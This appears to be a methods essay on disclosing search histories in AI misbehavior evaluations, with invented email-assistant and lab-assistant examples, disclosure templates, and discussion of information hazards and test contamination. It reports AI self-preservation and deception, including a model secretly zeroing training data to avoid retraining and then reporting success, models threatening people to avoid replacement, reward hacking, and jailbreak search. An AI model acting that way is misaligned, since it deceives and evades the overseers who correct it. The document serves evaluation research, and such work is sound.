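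Developers can estimate how often a behavior appears in ordinary use if they start from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a uniform random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, removed identifying details, kept the conversation up to that point, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers applied the same grading to real traffic to check the estimates.

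They compared this with an existing OpenAI test built from user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the selected prompts. The selected prompts also came from real users, which suggests that realistic wording isn't enough to make a test predictive when prompts are chosen for their results.

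Estimates from even a random sample can be badly wrong about rare behavior. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show one form of reward hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Assuming that each rate would match the previous model's did about as well overall as their predictions, partly because many rates hardly changed.

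Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still useful predictions, so outside researchers could try the method. The method would be harder to apply to the email assistant, because its behavior depends on the contents of an inbox, and tools that rely on outside information are difficult to simulate realistically. Most authors will have to say that they don't know the ordinary rate.

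There is also no standard factor for scaling a rate from a test down to a rate for ordinary use. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) describes a method that steers a model toward a behavior by shifting the probabilities of its outputs. In six combinations of model and behavior, researchers needed between 11 and 898 unsteered replies to match the score of one steered reply. Two combinations had nearly the same average score without steering, 28% and 27%, but one needed 63 unsteered replies and the other needed 491.

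### The chance that a smaller search would have found it

A reader may also want to know how easily the researcher could have missed the behavior. Call a variant strong if it produced threats in at least three of its ten runs. Six of the 150 variants were strong. (If every variant had the same true rate of 4%, luck alone would make about one of them look strong, so perhaps not all six deserve the name.)

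Suppose a team with a smaller budget had tried only some of these variants, chosen at random. If n is the number of variants, h the number of strong ones, and m the number the team tries, the chance of including at least one strong variant is

1 − C(n − h, m) / C(n, m).

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m variants from n, and C(n − h, m) is the number of those choices that miss every strong variant. The second divided by the first is the chance of finding none. With n = 150, h = 6 and m = 10, the formula gives about a 34% chance of finding at least one. A team that tried ten variants would miss all six strong ones about two times in three, and might conclude that the assistant rarely makes threats. Trying 17 variants would give the team a better than even chance of finding one, and trying 50 would give it a 92% chance.

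Programmers know this formula as pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses it to estimate the chance that at least one of k programs written by a model works, given how many of a larger batch worked. The paper also warns against the shortcut 1 − (1 − h/n)^m, which tends to underestimate the chance. In the example, the shortcut gives 33.5% instead of 34.4%, but the gap widens when the smaller search covers more of the variants.

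*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula assumes each attempt is an independent draw from the same source. This is true when a model answers one programming question 200 times, but most searches for misbehavior break the assumption. For example, a researcher may read the transcripts from each variant and use them to write a better one.

Suppose the first 120 of the 150 variants included no strong ones. At variant 121, the researcher made the chief executive unreachable, and that variant and five later ones were strong. Ten variants drawn at random from the whole log would still include a strong one 34% of the time. But that figure wouldn't apply to a new team starting from scratch, which would probably write variants like the first 120, all of which failed. It also wouldn't apply to a team that had read the paper and started from the unreachable chief executive. If that team's ten variants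 were like random draws from the last 30, it would find a strong one about 93% of the time.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) deals with the same problem for a method that generates related attempts. According to its appendix, the formula is then a biased estimate of what new attempts would achieve, but it still correctly gives the chance that a random subset of the attempts already made contains a success. An author can use the formula in this narrower sense by writing "ten variants drawn at random from our log" rather than "a team that tried ten variants". It also helps to report when the first strong variant appeared, because readers learn more about the difficulty of the search from "The first strong variant was number 121 of 150" than from the 34%.

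### More runs find more variants that can fail

Another weakness of the share of variants with at least one hit is that it rises with the number of runs, even if the model stays the same. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured this increase in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They gave a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 313 harmful requests from the published StrongREJECT test and collected 25 responses to each. A grading model labeled each response as a failure or not. The table shows the results when the model had no safety instructions.

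| Responses per prompt | Prompts with at least one failure | Share of prompts | Failures among all responses | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 of 313 | 11.5% | 93 of 1,565 | 5.9% |
| 25 | 57 of 313 | 18.2% | 485 of 7,825 | 6.2% |

Collecting five times as many responses revealed 21 more prompts that could fail, but the share of responses that failed barely changed. The same thing happened with 5,694 prompts from another test, AIRBench. A run with five responses per prompt found at least one failure on 771 prompts, and a separate run with 150 responses per prompt found at least one on 1,554. The failure rate per response was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second.

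Some of the newly found prompts may have been counted because of grading errors. One of the researchers labeled 200 AIRBench responses without seeing the automatic labels and judged that about a fifth of the responses the grader had called failures were not failures. Such errors distort a count of prompts with at least one failure more than they distort the failure rate per response, because one mistake is enough to put a prompt in the wrong group. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, a prompt that never fails has a 14% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 responses, while the failure rate per response rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

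In the invented search, 110 variants produced no threats in ten runs each, which can't rule out a true rate as high as 26% for any one of them. If each of these variants had a true rate of 1%, running each one 90 more times would produce at least one threat in about 65 of them. The share of all variants with at least one threat would rise from 27% to about 70%, and someone comparing the two figures might think the assistant had become much more dangerous.

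An author should therefore write "27% of variants produced a threat in at least one of ten runs", never just "27% of variants produced threats". If some variants had more runs than others, the author can count only the first ten of each. Jones and colleagues' behavior frequency is steadier, because it asks whether a variant's rate exceeds a threshold, and more runs make that rate more precise without pushing it upward. In the example, six of the 150 variants (4%) had a pilot rate of at least 25%. (That this equals the share of runs with a threat is a coincidence.)

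### When two rates can be compared

Readers will compare published rates whether or not the authors want them to. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing the success rates of attacks on AI models. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. The paper exempts testing that only aims to find examples of bad behavior, so authors who claim only that a behavior can occur don't have to meet these conditions.

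One of their cases shows how easily researchers can miss the first condition. A study of jailbreaks reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. For each harmful request, the researchers took one response using the rival method. Using their own, they took eight responses at each of 49 settings and had a scoring model pick the most promising of the 392. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 succeeded. Much of the gap may therefore come from the number of attempts.

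To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes the output very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judging models, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable. Still, a method that beats a single plain request may owe much of its advantage to the extra attempts.

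Readers could make the same mistake with the invented search. One author could report that 27% of variants produced threats, and another could report a threat rate of 4%. Readers would probably conclude that the first author had tested a much worse model, although both figures come from the same 1,500 runs.

Accuracy is the second condition, and it depends heavily on the judge. If a judge catches a share T of real hits and wrongly flags a share F of harmless runs, the rate it reports will on average be

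T × (true rate) + F × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both misbehave half the time, with a judge that classifies 80% of each model's outputs correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend checking the judge separately for each model and each method of attack.

False alarms distort low rates the most. Suppose the judge in the email study catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs. A reported rate of 31% would correspond to a true rate of about 33%, which is close enough. A reported rate of 4% would correspond to a true rate of about 2.3%, and roughly half of the 60 hits in the search would be false alarms. An author who wants to publish the 4% figure should have a person read all 60 hits.

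The scenarios also have to test what the author says they test. When Chouldechova and colleagues read ten prompts that another study had used as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless requests. Authors often can't fix such problems afterwards unless they logged results in fine detail, which is a good reason to publish each run's outcome along with the totals.

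Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to study how a rate changes when researchers alter one feature of a scenario. They point out that a high rate of resisting shutdown could mean that a model tries to preserve itself, or only that researchers can push it into almost anything with a carefully built prompt. Varying the threat to the model helps distinguish these explanations, provided the researchers didn't tune the scenario with the threat always present. Järviniemi and colleagues measure changes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rise of four percentage points multiplies the odds by about 5.2 when it starts from 1%, but by only about 1.2 when it starts from 50%. Authors who report odds should also give the original rates, since most readers don't think in odds.

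### A real disclosure: the summer 2026 case studies

The 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study by Lynch and colleagues is one of the fuller disclosures in this field, and its section on sabotage is a good example. In the sabotage scenario, the target model is a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team plans to train away a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected, but the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post. In the main transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data for the planned change with zeros, so the training ran but removed nothing. It then reported a successful run and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly.

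The researchers ran the fixed scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of its 20 runs. It hid 11 of these interventions and told the team about the other eight. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Hiding a change from the team is much worse than openly putting a job on hold, and a headline of "95% sabotage" would merge the two. The Wilson interval for Gemini's covert rate is wide, from about 34% to 74%, and the researchers say that 20 runs are too few to rank models.

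The researchers name the models they mainly iterated against: Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for this scenario, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 for the one about a founder's fraud. This helps readers interpret the results. Gemini's high rate may partly reflect the tuning, but the scenario was also tuned against Opus 4.5, which intervened openly in eight runs and never acted covertly. The researchers' warning about low rates applies mainly to the other models.

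They also report how often each model said it might be in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of its 20 runs, far more than any model from another developer. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Excluding the 12 runs would change its covert rate only from 55% to 50%. Because the researchers give both counts, readers can check this themselves instead of trusting a rule for excluding runs.

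In another experiment, the researchers asked models to label transcripts of other models' behavior and told them that the labels would affect future training. Opus 4.8 at first gave the wrong label in 50.0% of its calls. When the team raised its output limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens, the rate rose to 74.4%. The lower limit had cut off some answers before the model reached a label, and counting those answers in the total had made the model look more accurate than it was. Many authors would have reported only the final figure, and readers wouldn't have learned how much it depended on the output limit.

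The researchers disclose much less about the search itself. The appendices mention other settings in which the team found misbehavior, including a cybersecurity agent and an agent facing shutdown. They also list four more scenarios about harmful requests: theft of assets in a divorce, coercion of a board member, workplace surveillance, and theft of a model's weights (the files that make up the model). The researchers describe striking transcripts from the divorce and boardroom scenarios but give no results for the other two. The models may have behaved well in those, or the team may never have finished them. The researchers do not state in the main text or the appendices how many scenarios they tried, how many variants of each they wrote, or how many they dropped.

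Readers can therefore work out the equivalent of the 31% in the invented example for each published scenario, but not the 27% or the 4%. The researchers publish the transcripts of the counted runs, including 240 for the sabotage scenario, and say that their online viewer holds all the transcripts from their experiments. Readers can't tell whether that includes the early variants, because the researchers give no total for the search. In describing how they measured frequency, the researchers name the judge, GPT-5.5, but not the auditor model. They also give no figures there for how often people agreed with the judge, though they say that their intervals don't account for the judge's errors.

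Published transcripts at least let readers catch small mistakes. The text says Grok 4.3 had the lowest intervention rate of all, at three in 20 runs, just after reporting two in 20 for Opus 4.7. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusions, and anyone can check the counts by reading the 40 transcripts.

### A model disclosure paragraph

The paragraph below covers the invented email-assistant study. An author could put it in the methods section and fill in the bracketed parts.

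> We searched for a situation in which [exact model version], working as an email assistant, would threaten someone to avoid replacement. We counted a run as a hit if the assistant told a person that it would reveal damaging information unless the replacement stopped. After about 30 informal trials that we did not log, we wrote 200 variants of one scenario, a number we had set in advance, and ran each ten times on this model only. We adapted many variants from earlier ones that had produced hits. The email tool failed in 30 variants, which left them with no usable runs. Under a rule we wrote before the search, we dropped another 20 because the model said it suspected a test in at least half of their runs. These 20 had no hits. Of the remaining 150 variants, 110 produced no hits, 34 produced one, and six produced three to six each. In total, 60 of 1,500 runs were hits (4%), and 40 of 150 variants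 produced at least one hit in ten runs (27%, or 24% if we include the 20 dropped for suspicion). We chose the variant with the most hits (6 of 10) and ran it 100 more times without changing it. All 100 runs were usable, and 31 were hits (31%, 95% Wilson interval 23% to 41%). [Judge model] classified the transcripts. One of us read all the hits from the search and the 100 later runs, plus 100 other transcripts chosen at random, and agreed with every label. We designed these variants to produce threats, so these rates don't estimate how often the model makes threats in ordinary use. The log, including the dropped variants, is at [location].

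This takes about 270 words. If space is short, the flow diagram can replace several sentences. The paragraph leaves out the 34% from the discovery formula because the author built many variants on earlier successes, and readers would probably take the figure as a forecast for a new team.

An abstract has much less room, but one sentence can include both the search and the rate in new runs: "In a scenario that we selected from 200 variants for its high rate of threats, the model made threats in 31 of 100 new runs."

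## What disclosure costs the authors

An author with a complete log could write a paragraph like that one in an hour or two. Most of the effort goes into keeping the log and making it fit for strangers to read. Some authors will also worry about how the numbers make them look.

### Time and money

Navaie lists the costs of following the ECAISA code as documentation, packaging, independent verification, and time to coordinate reviews, but gives no hours or prices. Navaie asks teams that try the code to publish their costs and any errors it caught, but no AI safety team seems to have published such figures yet. Any cost estimate for the invented email-assistant study, which ran each of 200 variants ten times, would be a rough guess.

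Keeping the log takes little work, because testing tools save most of it automatically. The researcher mainly has to write down why they changed or dropped each variant. At a minute per variant, that takes a little over three hours, spread across the whole search.

Explaining the exclusions is also quick if the researcher noted the reasons at the time, because they then only need to be counted. Otherwise someone has to reread transcripts. At two per variant and five minutes each, this would take about 33 hours, and that person would still have to guess what the researcher was thinking. Skipping the log therefore saves time only if the team never intends to disclose.

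Cleaning the log for publication probably takes longest. Working files tend to contain passwords, colleagues' names, and half-finished prompts that make sense only to the person who wrote them. Navaie's rubric gives full marks for materials only if the team also publishes a numbered version with a permanent identifier, describes the software needed to run it, states the license, and says who will maintain it. Maintenance continues long after the paper is out, which is difficult for a student about to graduate. A team short of time could publish only the table of variants, with counts and reasons, but readers could not then check the counts.

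The main burden of fresh runs is money rather than time. In the email-assistant study, 100 fresh runs add 5% to the 2,000 the researcher had already started. The cost depends on the number of variants and models in the paper, not on the length of the search. Lynch and colleagues counted 760 runs for their three agent scenarios, at 20 runs per model. A team that found its result after only 30 runs would more than quadruple its total by adding 100. It could add 30 instead and accept a wider margin of error. With 9 hits in 30 runs, the 95% interval is 17% to 48%, compared with 23% to 41% for 31 hits in 100.

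Independent verification, in which an outside team tries to break the result, is probably the most expensive item on Navaie's list. Authors can publish a search history without it, so complaints about the cost of the whole code don't necessarily apply to publishing the history.

### The speed objection

Developers release new models every few months, and a warning about a model is less useful once its developer has replaced it. *From 8B to Frontier*, a small grant-funded study, tested 22 models on scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have substantially reduced the misbehavior in their latest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A team that had spent a year perfecting its report on the older models would have described a problem that both developers had apparently already reduced, at least in these scenarios.

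Summerfield and colleagues partly accept this objection. They grant that a study with every possible control condition may come out too late to have much impact, and that a quick, cursory report is sometimes the right choice. But they think the balance has tipped "excessively towards speed" and want rigor to count equally. They don't estimate how long a more rigorous study would take.

Apollo Research opened a note on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 3.7 by warning that the work was unfinished and less rigorous than its published papers. Summerfield and colleagues praise the warning but point out that it can't stop others from citing such work as firmer evidence than it is. They also reject the argument that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence, because research that isn't credible harms the whole field.

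This dispute is mostly about control conditions, which require new experiments, whereas a search history describes experiments the team has already run. If the guesses above are roughly right, disclosure would delay a team with a good log by days, not months. The team could also publish the warning with a short statement about the search and release the cleaned log later. The longer blackmail study that followed the system card would have been a natural place to report the missing counts.

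Rapid change in models is also a reason to keep the search history. When old prompts stop producing blackmail in a new model, researchers have to search again, and they are less likely to give up after five attempts if they know the first team needed 300.

### Matching the duties to the claim

ECAISA has four tiers, which Navaie designed partly to avoid burdening early work.

| Tier | Claims it covers | Minimum duties |
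|---|---|---|
| T0, exploratory | Early ideas and hypotheses, with no claims about deployment | Label conjectures, list the main uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| T1, research | Empirical claims used to steer research | Write or register a plan, report all results including nulls, supply materials for replication |
| T2, safety | Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures | Obtain an independent replication or adversarial test, publish a red-team report, audit the uncertainties, justify anything withheld |
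| T3, deployment-critical | Claims used to justify deployment or governance decisions | Follow all eight principles, unless a documented information hazard prevents it |

A team with a striking early result could publish it immediately, clearly labeled as T0, without any search history. This answers the objection about speed for preliminary work, but not for the warnings where speed matters most. If policymakers, the intended audience of the blackmail exercise, used it to justify a decision, the claim would belong in T3, whose duties include outside verification. The more directly a warning is meant to prompt action, the longer its authors would need to prepare it.

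The tier also depends on how other people use the claim, which the authors can't control. A minister might quote an exploratory note a week after it appears. T2 covers claims that a method makes models safer, so a claim that a model is dangerous has to go in T1 or T3, which have very different duties.

Authors could also pick a low tier to avoid the work. Navaie proposes independent checks on randomly selected T2 and T3 claims, and argues that this would stop laboratories from passing off their strongest claims as lower-tier. But claims labeled T1 would never be checked this way.

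The tiers work better if a team publishes early at a low tier but keeps the log that a higher tier would require. The team can arrange a replication a year later if the claim turns out to matter, but it needs to log its reasons for abandoning a variant at the time.

### Looking worse by saying more

Suppose two teams each try 200 variants and publish the same one, reporting a rate of 31%. Only the first team says that it tried 200. Many readers will trust the second team more, because it seems to have found the behavior easily. A careful reader would suspect that the second team had searched too, but can't fault it for omitting the number while most papers do the same.

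The blackmail study shows that candor can expose an author to criticism. Commentators such as thezvi repeated Lynch's remark about "hundreds of prompts". *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, published on the same day as the study, already addressed the complaint that the scenarios had taken hundreds of iterations. It defended the study as an existence proof and argued that similar results across the major developers' models made p-hacking an unlikely explanation.

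About a year later, David Sacks used the number against the researchers, telling Fox Business that they "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get the headline they wanted. Lynch's post had said only "hundreds", and the article gives no source for "over 200". Sacks also argued that the setup made blackmail the only logical result, that the model was following instructions rather than scheming, and that nobody had seen the behavior outside tests.

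The number of attempts supports less of Sacks's criticism than it seems to. It suggests that blackmail was hard to produce in the model the team used to tune the prompts. Whether that model was following instructions depends on what the final prompt said, and a shorter search could have ended with the same prompt. The prompts then worked unchanged on other companies' models, which Sacks doesn't mention in the remarks Fox Business quotes.

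Anthropic had also written that it knew of no real cases, that its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur, and that the aim was early warning. Lynch and colleagues have since pointed to a single incident outside a test, which involved coercion but not blackmail. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure him to accept it.

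People who found the study alarming also misdescribed it. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said on the same show that every model had "burrowed into systems" it wasn't authorized to enter. But in the blackmail scenario, Anthropic had given the model access to the emails.

Fuller disclosure might have protected the team, depending on the counts. A high hit rate in the early runs would have made "over 200 times" a much weaker criticism, while a long string of failures would have strengthened Sacks's case. Lynch revealed enough to invite the criticism but not enough for anyone to answer it with data. The 2026 follow-up doesn't give the number of attempts. That omission may have had nothing to do with the reaction to Lynch's remark, but other authors could easily conclude that it's safer to leave the number out.

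### Getting everyone to disclose

Navaie treats adopting the code as a coordination problem. If only one laboratory follows it, that laboratory pays for documentation and outside checks while its competitors put the same effort into more capable models, which attract funding and staff. Each might accept the code if the others did, but loses by going first. Navaie is describing overhead, but the two teams with 200 variants face much the same problem with embarrassment. If every paper gave the number of variants, 200 might look ordinary and leaving the number out would look suspicious.

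Navaie suggests three ways to change the incentives. First, conferences and journals could accept T2 and T3 claims only with replication materials, an adversarial test and a record of uncertainties. For search histories, requiring authors to report the number of variants they tried would achieve a lot by itself. But many influential demonstrations never go through a conference or journal. Summerfield and colleagues observe that much research on scheming appears in blog posts and social media threads. As far as they could tell, none of the primary studies they reviewed as evidence of scheming had passed formal peer review. Anthropic published both the blackmail study and its follow-up on its own websites.

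Second, funders could reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. The money wouldn't pay for disclosure itself, but these teams would want the log, and a funder could require its grantees to provide one.

Third, regulators could add research reporting to the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act, and public bodies could ask for it when they buy AI systems. This could reach developers that don't need grants or conference papers. Navaie thinks regulation will take too long to rely on alone, and would start with venues and funders.

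All of these rules could favor large laboratories, which can pay people to do the paperwork. Navaie therefore wants the rules to come with replication funding, shared testing tools, computing credits, and help with packaging materials. Navaie also concedes that the rules might deter exploratory research, and says this needs empirical study.

### A minimum disclosure for a small team

A team with no grant for any of this can still keep a running tally of its variants and pay for 30 fresh runs. The following example, from an invented two-person team, includes the most important facts:

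> We searched for a situation in which [exact model version] would threaten someone to avoid replacement, and we report the version that produced the most threats. We tried about 60 versions of three scenarios, usually three to five times each, on this model only. We dropped most of them because the model made no threats, but four others produced threats in at least a third of their runs. We then ran the published version 30 more times without changing it, and the model made threats in nine (30%, 95% Wilson interval 17% to 48%). This rate doesn't measure how often the model would make threats in ordinary use.

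Together with the exact prompt and the definition of a threat, this disclosure is enough to support the claim that the behavior can occur and to give a rough rate for one variant. A claim about what causes the threats, or a claim that the model is safe, needs more detail about the search.

Without a full log, outsiders can't check most of what the log would have let them check. They can't confirm the figure of 60 or find out whether some of the quiet variants had a broken tool. Because the number of runs varied, they can't calculate a meaningful rate for the whole search. They also can't apply a stricter definition of a threat to the old transcripts or try the rejected variants on next year's model. The team could make some of this possible later by saving the raw files now, even if nobody has time to clean them.

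## Handling search histories that contain hazardous material

Some teams keep their raw files private because publishing them could cause harm, which is a better reason than lack of time. Researchers call the risk of harm from publishing true information an *information hazard*. Publishing a search history can cause two kinds of harm, which call for different precautions. One is *misuse*, in which someone uses the material to get dangerous help from a model. The other is *contamination*, in which the material ends up in the training data of later models and spoils later tests.

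### Misuse

Suppose a team is looking for prompts that get a model to give dangerous instructions despite its safeguards. If the team publishes only the prompt that worked, the developer can usually block it. A full log is more useful to an attacker because it shows which changes brought the model closer to complying and which made no difference. An attacker could use this to write a new prompt after the developer blocks the old one, or to adapt the old one to another company's model. The reasons for each change tell careful readers a lot about the search, but they are therefore also among the riskiest things to publish.

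Attackers can find jailbreaks without such logs. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. The methods combined simple techniques that were already public, so one more log might add little, though it could still save an attacker most of the work of searching.

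Most of the searches described so far carry little risk of misuse. For example, the log of the email-assistant study shows how to make a model threaten a fictional manager, but anyone who wants to send a threat can write one without help. The concern applies mainly to searches for ways around safeguards and to transcripts that contain weapons instructions or working cyberattacks.

### Contamination

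Developers train language models on text from the web, which can include published test scenarios. A model that has seen a scenario in training might recognize it and behave unusually well, or it might repeat misbehavior described in its training text.

Henselmans and Libert (2026) looked for signs of this in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*. They started from an insider-trading scenario that Scheurer and colleagues released in November 2023, in which GPT-4 often traded on inside information under pressure and then hid the fact. Henselmans and Libert produced 200 rewordings with the same meaning, 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. They ran each version 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the illegal trade instead of refusing.

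*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, published by the research group Aithos, gives the full results. With the published prompt, Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs and Llama 3.3 in more than 85%. Both models almost never made it with the much shorter versions, and Qwen 3 almost never made it with the much longer ones either. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time.

Aithos describes both Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 as refusing most of the rewordings. That is generous to Llama 3.3, which reliably refused only the 50 much shorter ones. Qwen 3 also failed on rewordings close to the original length, about as often as on the original, so its failures didn't depend only on the exact published words.

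Henselmans and Libert suspect that the prompt was in both models' training data. They didn't compare otherwise identical models trained with and without it, and other explanations fit too. Claude Haiku 3 also failed most often around the published prompt, although its training data should predate the prompt's release. Aithos suggests that the prompt's length and structure happen to be effective at producing violations in such older models, and the same could be true of the newer ones. Researchers also tend to publish a prompt that works, so rewording it will often lower the rate through regression to the mean. Small changes can also have large effects in this kind of scenario. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) found that superficial edits alone raised three models' violation rates from zero to between 70% and 88%.

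The Aithos analysis also appeared as *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* (Libert and Henselmans, 2026), and the two titles suggest different remedies. Keeping prompts out of public view would mean withholding much of a search history. If the aim is only to keep them out of training data, authors could publish the history and ask developers to filter it out. Scheurer and colleagues had prepared for such filtering by adding a *canary string*, a unique marker that developers can search for and exclude, though it works only if developers use it.

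A broader worry is that any text about misbehaving AI, even without the prompts, could make later models misbehave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training small, 6.9-billion-parameter language models on web text with different amounts of material about AI. Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. One action was misaligned, such as deceiving evaluators to preserve the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any safety training.

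| Training text | Questions matched to the added documents | Questions on which the team wrote no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made a clear difference, so what models read about AI does seem to affect them. But the added documents about misaligned AI made up about 1% of all the training text, with an average of 2,780 for each matched question, and they raised the rate by only six points. They had no effect on the other questions. After standard training in helpfulness and safety, the model that had read them chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. (When the team added such documents only late in training, an increase did survive.)

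One team's search history would be far less than 1% of a model's training data. Tice and colleagues caution that their models are far behind the leading ones, that they could train each version only once, and that choosing between two options is a crude test. Their results still give authors little reason to withhold counts or general descriptions. The documents with the largest effect described an AI acting well in a high-stakes situation, often after considering the alternative. Most runs in a search history also end well, as did 1,440 of the 1,500 in the email-assistant study. A full log might be better training material than the one alarming transcript authors usually publish, but nobody has tested this. Uneventful transcripts also rarely show why the model behaved well.

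Contamination is mainly a reason to protect scenarios that someone wants to reuse as tests. A team with 200 variants could keep 40 of them, chosen at random, private and publish the rest with a canary string.

### What authors can publish without the prompts

The flow diagram and rates in a search history contain no prompts, so even a team with very dangerous material can usually publish its counts, hit rates and reasons for dropping variants. It can also describe the scenario broadly, for example as "a user asks a laboratory assistant for restricted information".

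Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of the security flaws that its models find in open-source software, but withholds most of the details until maintainers have had time to fix the flaws. By November 2, 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real (94.2%). Readers can see from these counts that the firms had checked only about one candidate in six, but the counts would not help anyone attack a program. The 94.2% rate may not hold for the unchecked candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to severe flaws.

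Leaving out summary figures makes a result less credible. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but more than 99% of the flaws found were still unpatched, so it couldn't describe them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* dismissed the announcement as part marketing. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the system card's cybersecurity section gave no count of newly found flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. Anthropic could have published all three without revealing any of the flaws.

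The technical post that came with the announcement was better on this point. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report finding a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD after a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The same warning applies to a prompt that worked on the 300th attempt.

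Occasionally even the amount of effort behind a result is sensitive. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding their methods and exact timelines. They don't say why, but an attacker could use a timeline to estimate how much work a similar discovery would take. A team that reports "we succeeded on the third attempt" gives away the same kind of information. For most jailbreaks, the public gains more from knowing this than attackers do, but a team with an exceptionally dangerous result could give a range instead of an exact number of attempts.

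### ECAISA's ladder and review committee

Navaie's code lets authors withhold material that is dangerous or commercially confidential, provided they disclose that they are doing so. It sets out a *disclosure ladder* with four levels:

- **L0, public:** Authors release the code, data, evaluation software and aggregate results.
- **L1, public with redactions:** Authors release the material without the risky prompts, model weights or attack details, and record why they removed them.
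- **L2, controlled access:** Authors share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, such as a team trying to replicate the result.
- **L3, delayed release:** Authors announce now that the material exists and why they are holding it back, and release it once the risk has fallen.

Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how to make the drug.

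A committee reviews each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert in the subject. A company can use its internal safety team instead of the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but claims in tier T2 or above still need a named external reviewer. T3 claims, which people use to justify deployment or policy, need a standing body with recorded minutes, like the ethics boards that review medical research.

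The committee fills in and signs a five-part template:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
4. which level of the ladder applies
5. the date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

If any part is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee then publishes a log entry with the level, the review date, the categories of material withheld and the names of the people who signed. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee decides the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

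The procedure doesn't specify how the committee should settle disagreements, and one of the committee's members is the lead researcher, who may be embarrassed by the withheld material. The template has authors state who could misuse the material, which makes no sense for contamination because it can happen without anyone intending harm. This field doesn't fit trade secrets either, although the ladder covers them, so a company might be tempted to describe a trade secret as a hazard. Authors can avoid this confusion by stating which of the three reasons for withholding material applies to each item.

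### A worked example

In a hypothetical search, a team tests whether a model working as a laboratory assistant will give a user dangerous biological information. The team writes 120 variants and plans ten runs of each. A software fault ruins ten variants. Of the other 110, 92 produce no hits and 18 produce a total of 47 hits. The team freezes one of the 18 and runs it 50 more times, which gives 12 hits (24%, 95% Wilson interval 14% to 37%).

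The team could sort its material like this:

| Item | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of variants, runs and hits, including the fresh runs | L0 | They don't help anyone obtain the information |
| Reasons for dropping variants | L0 | Categories such as "software fault" are harmless |
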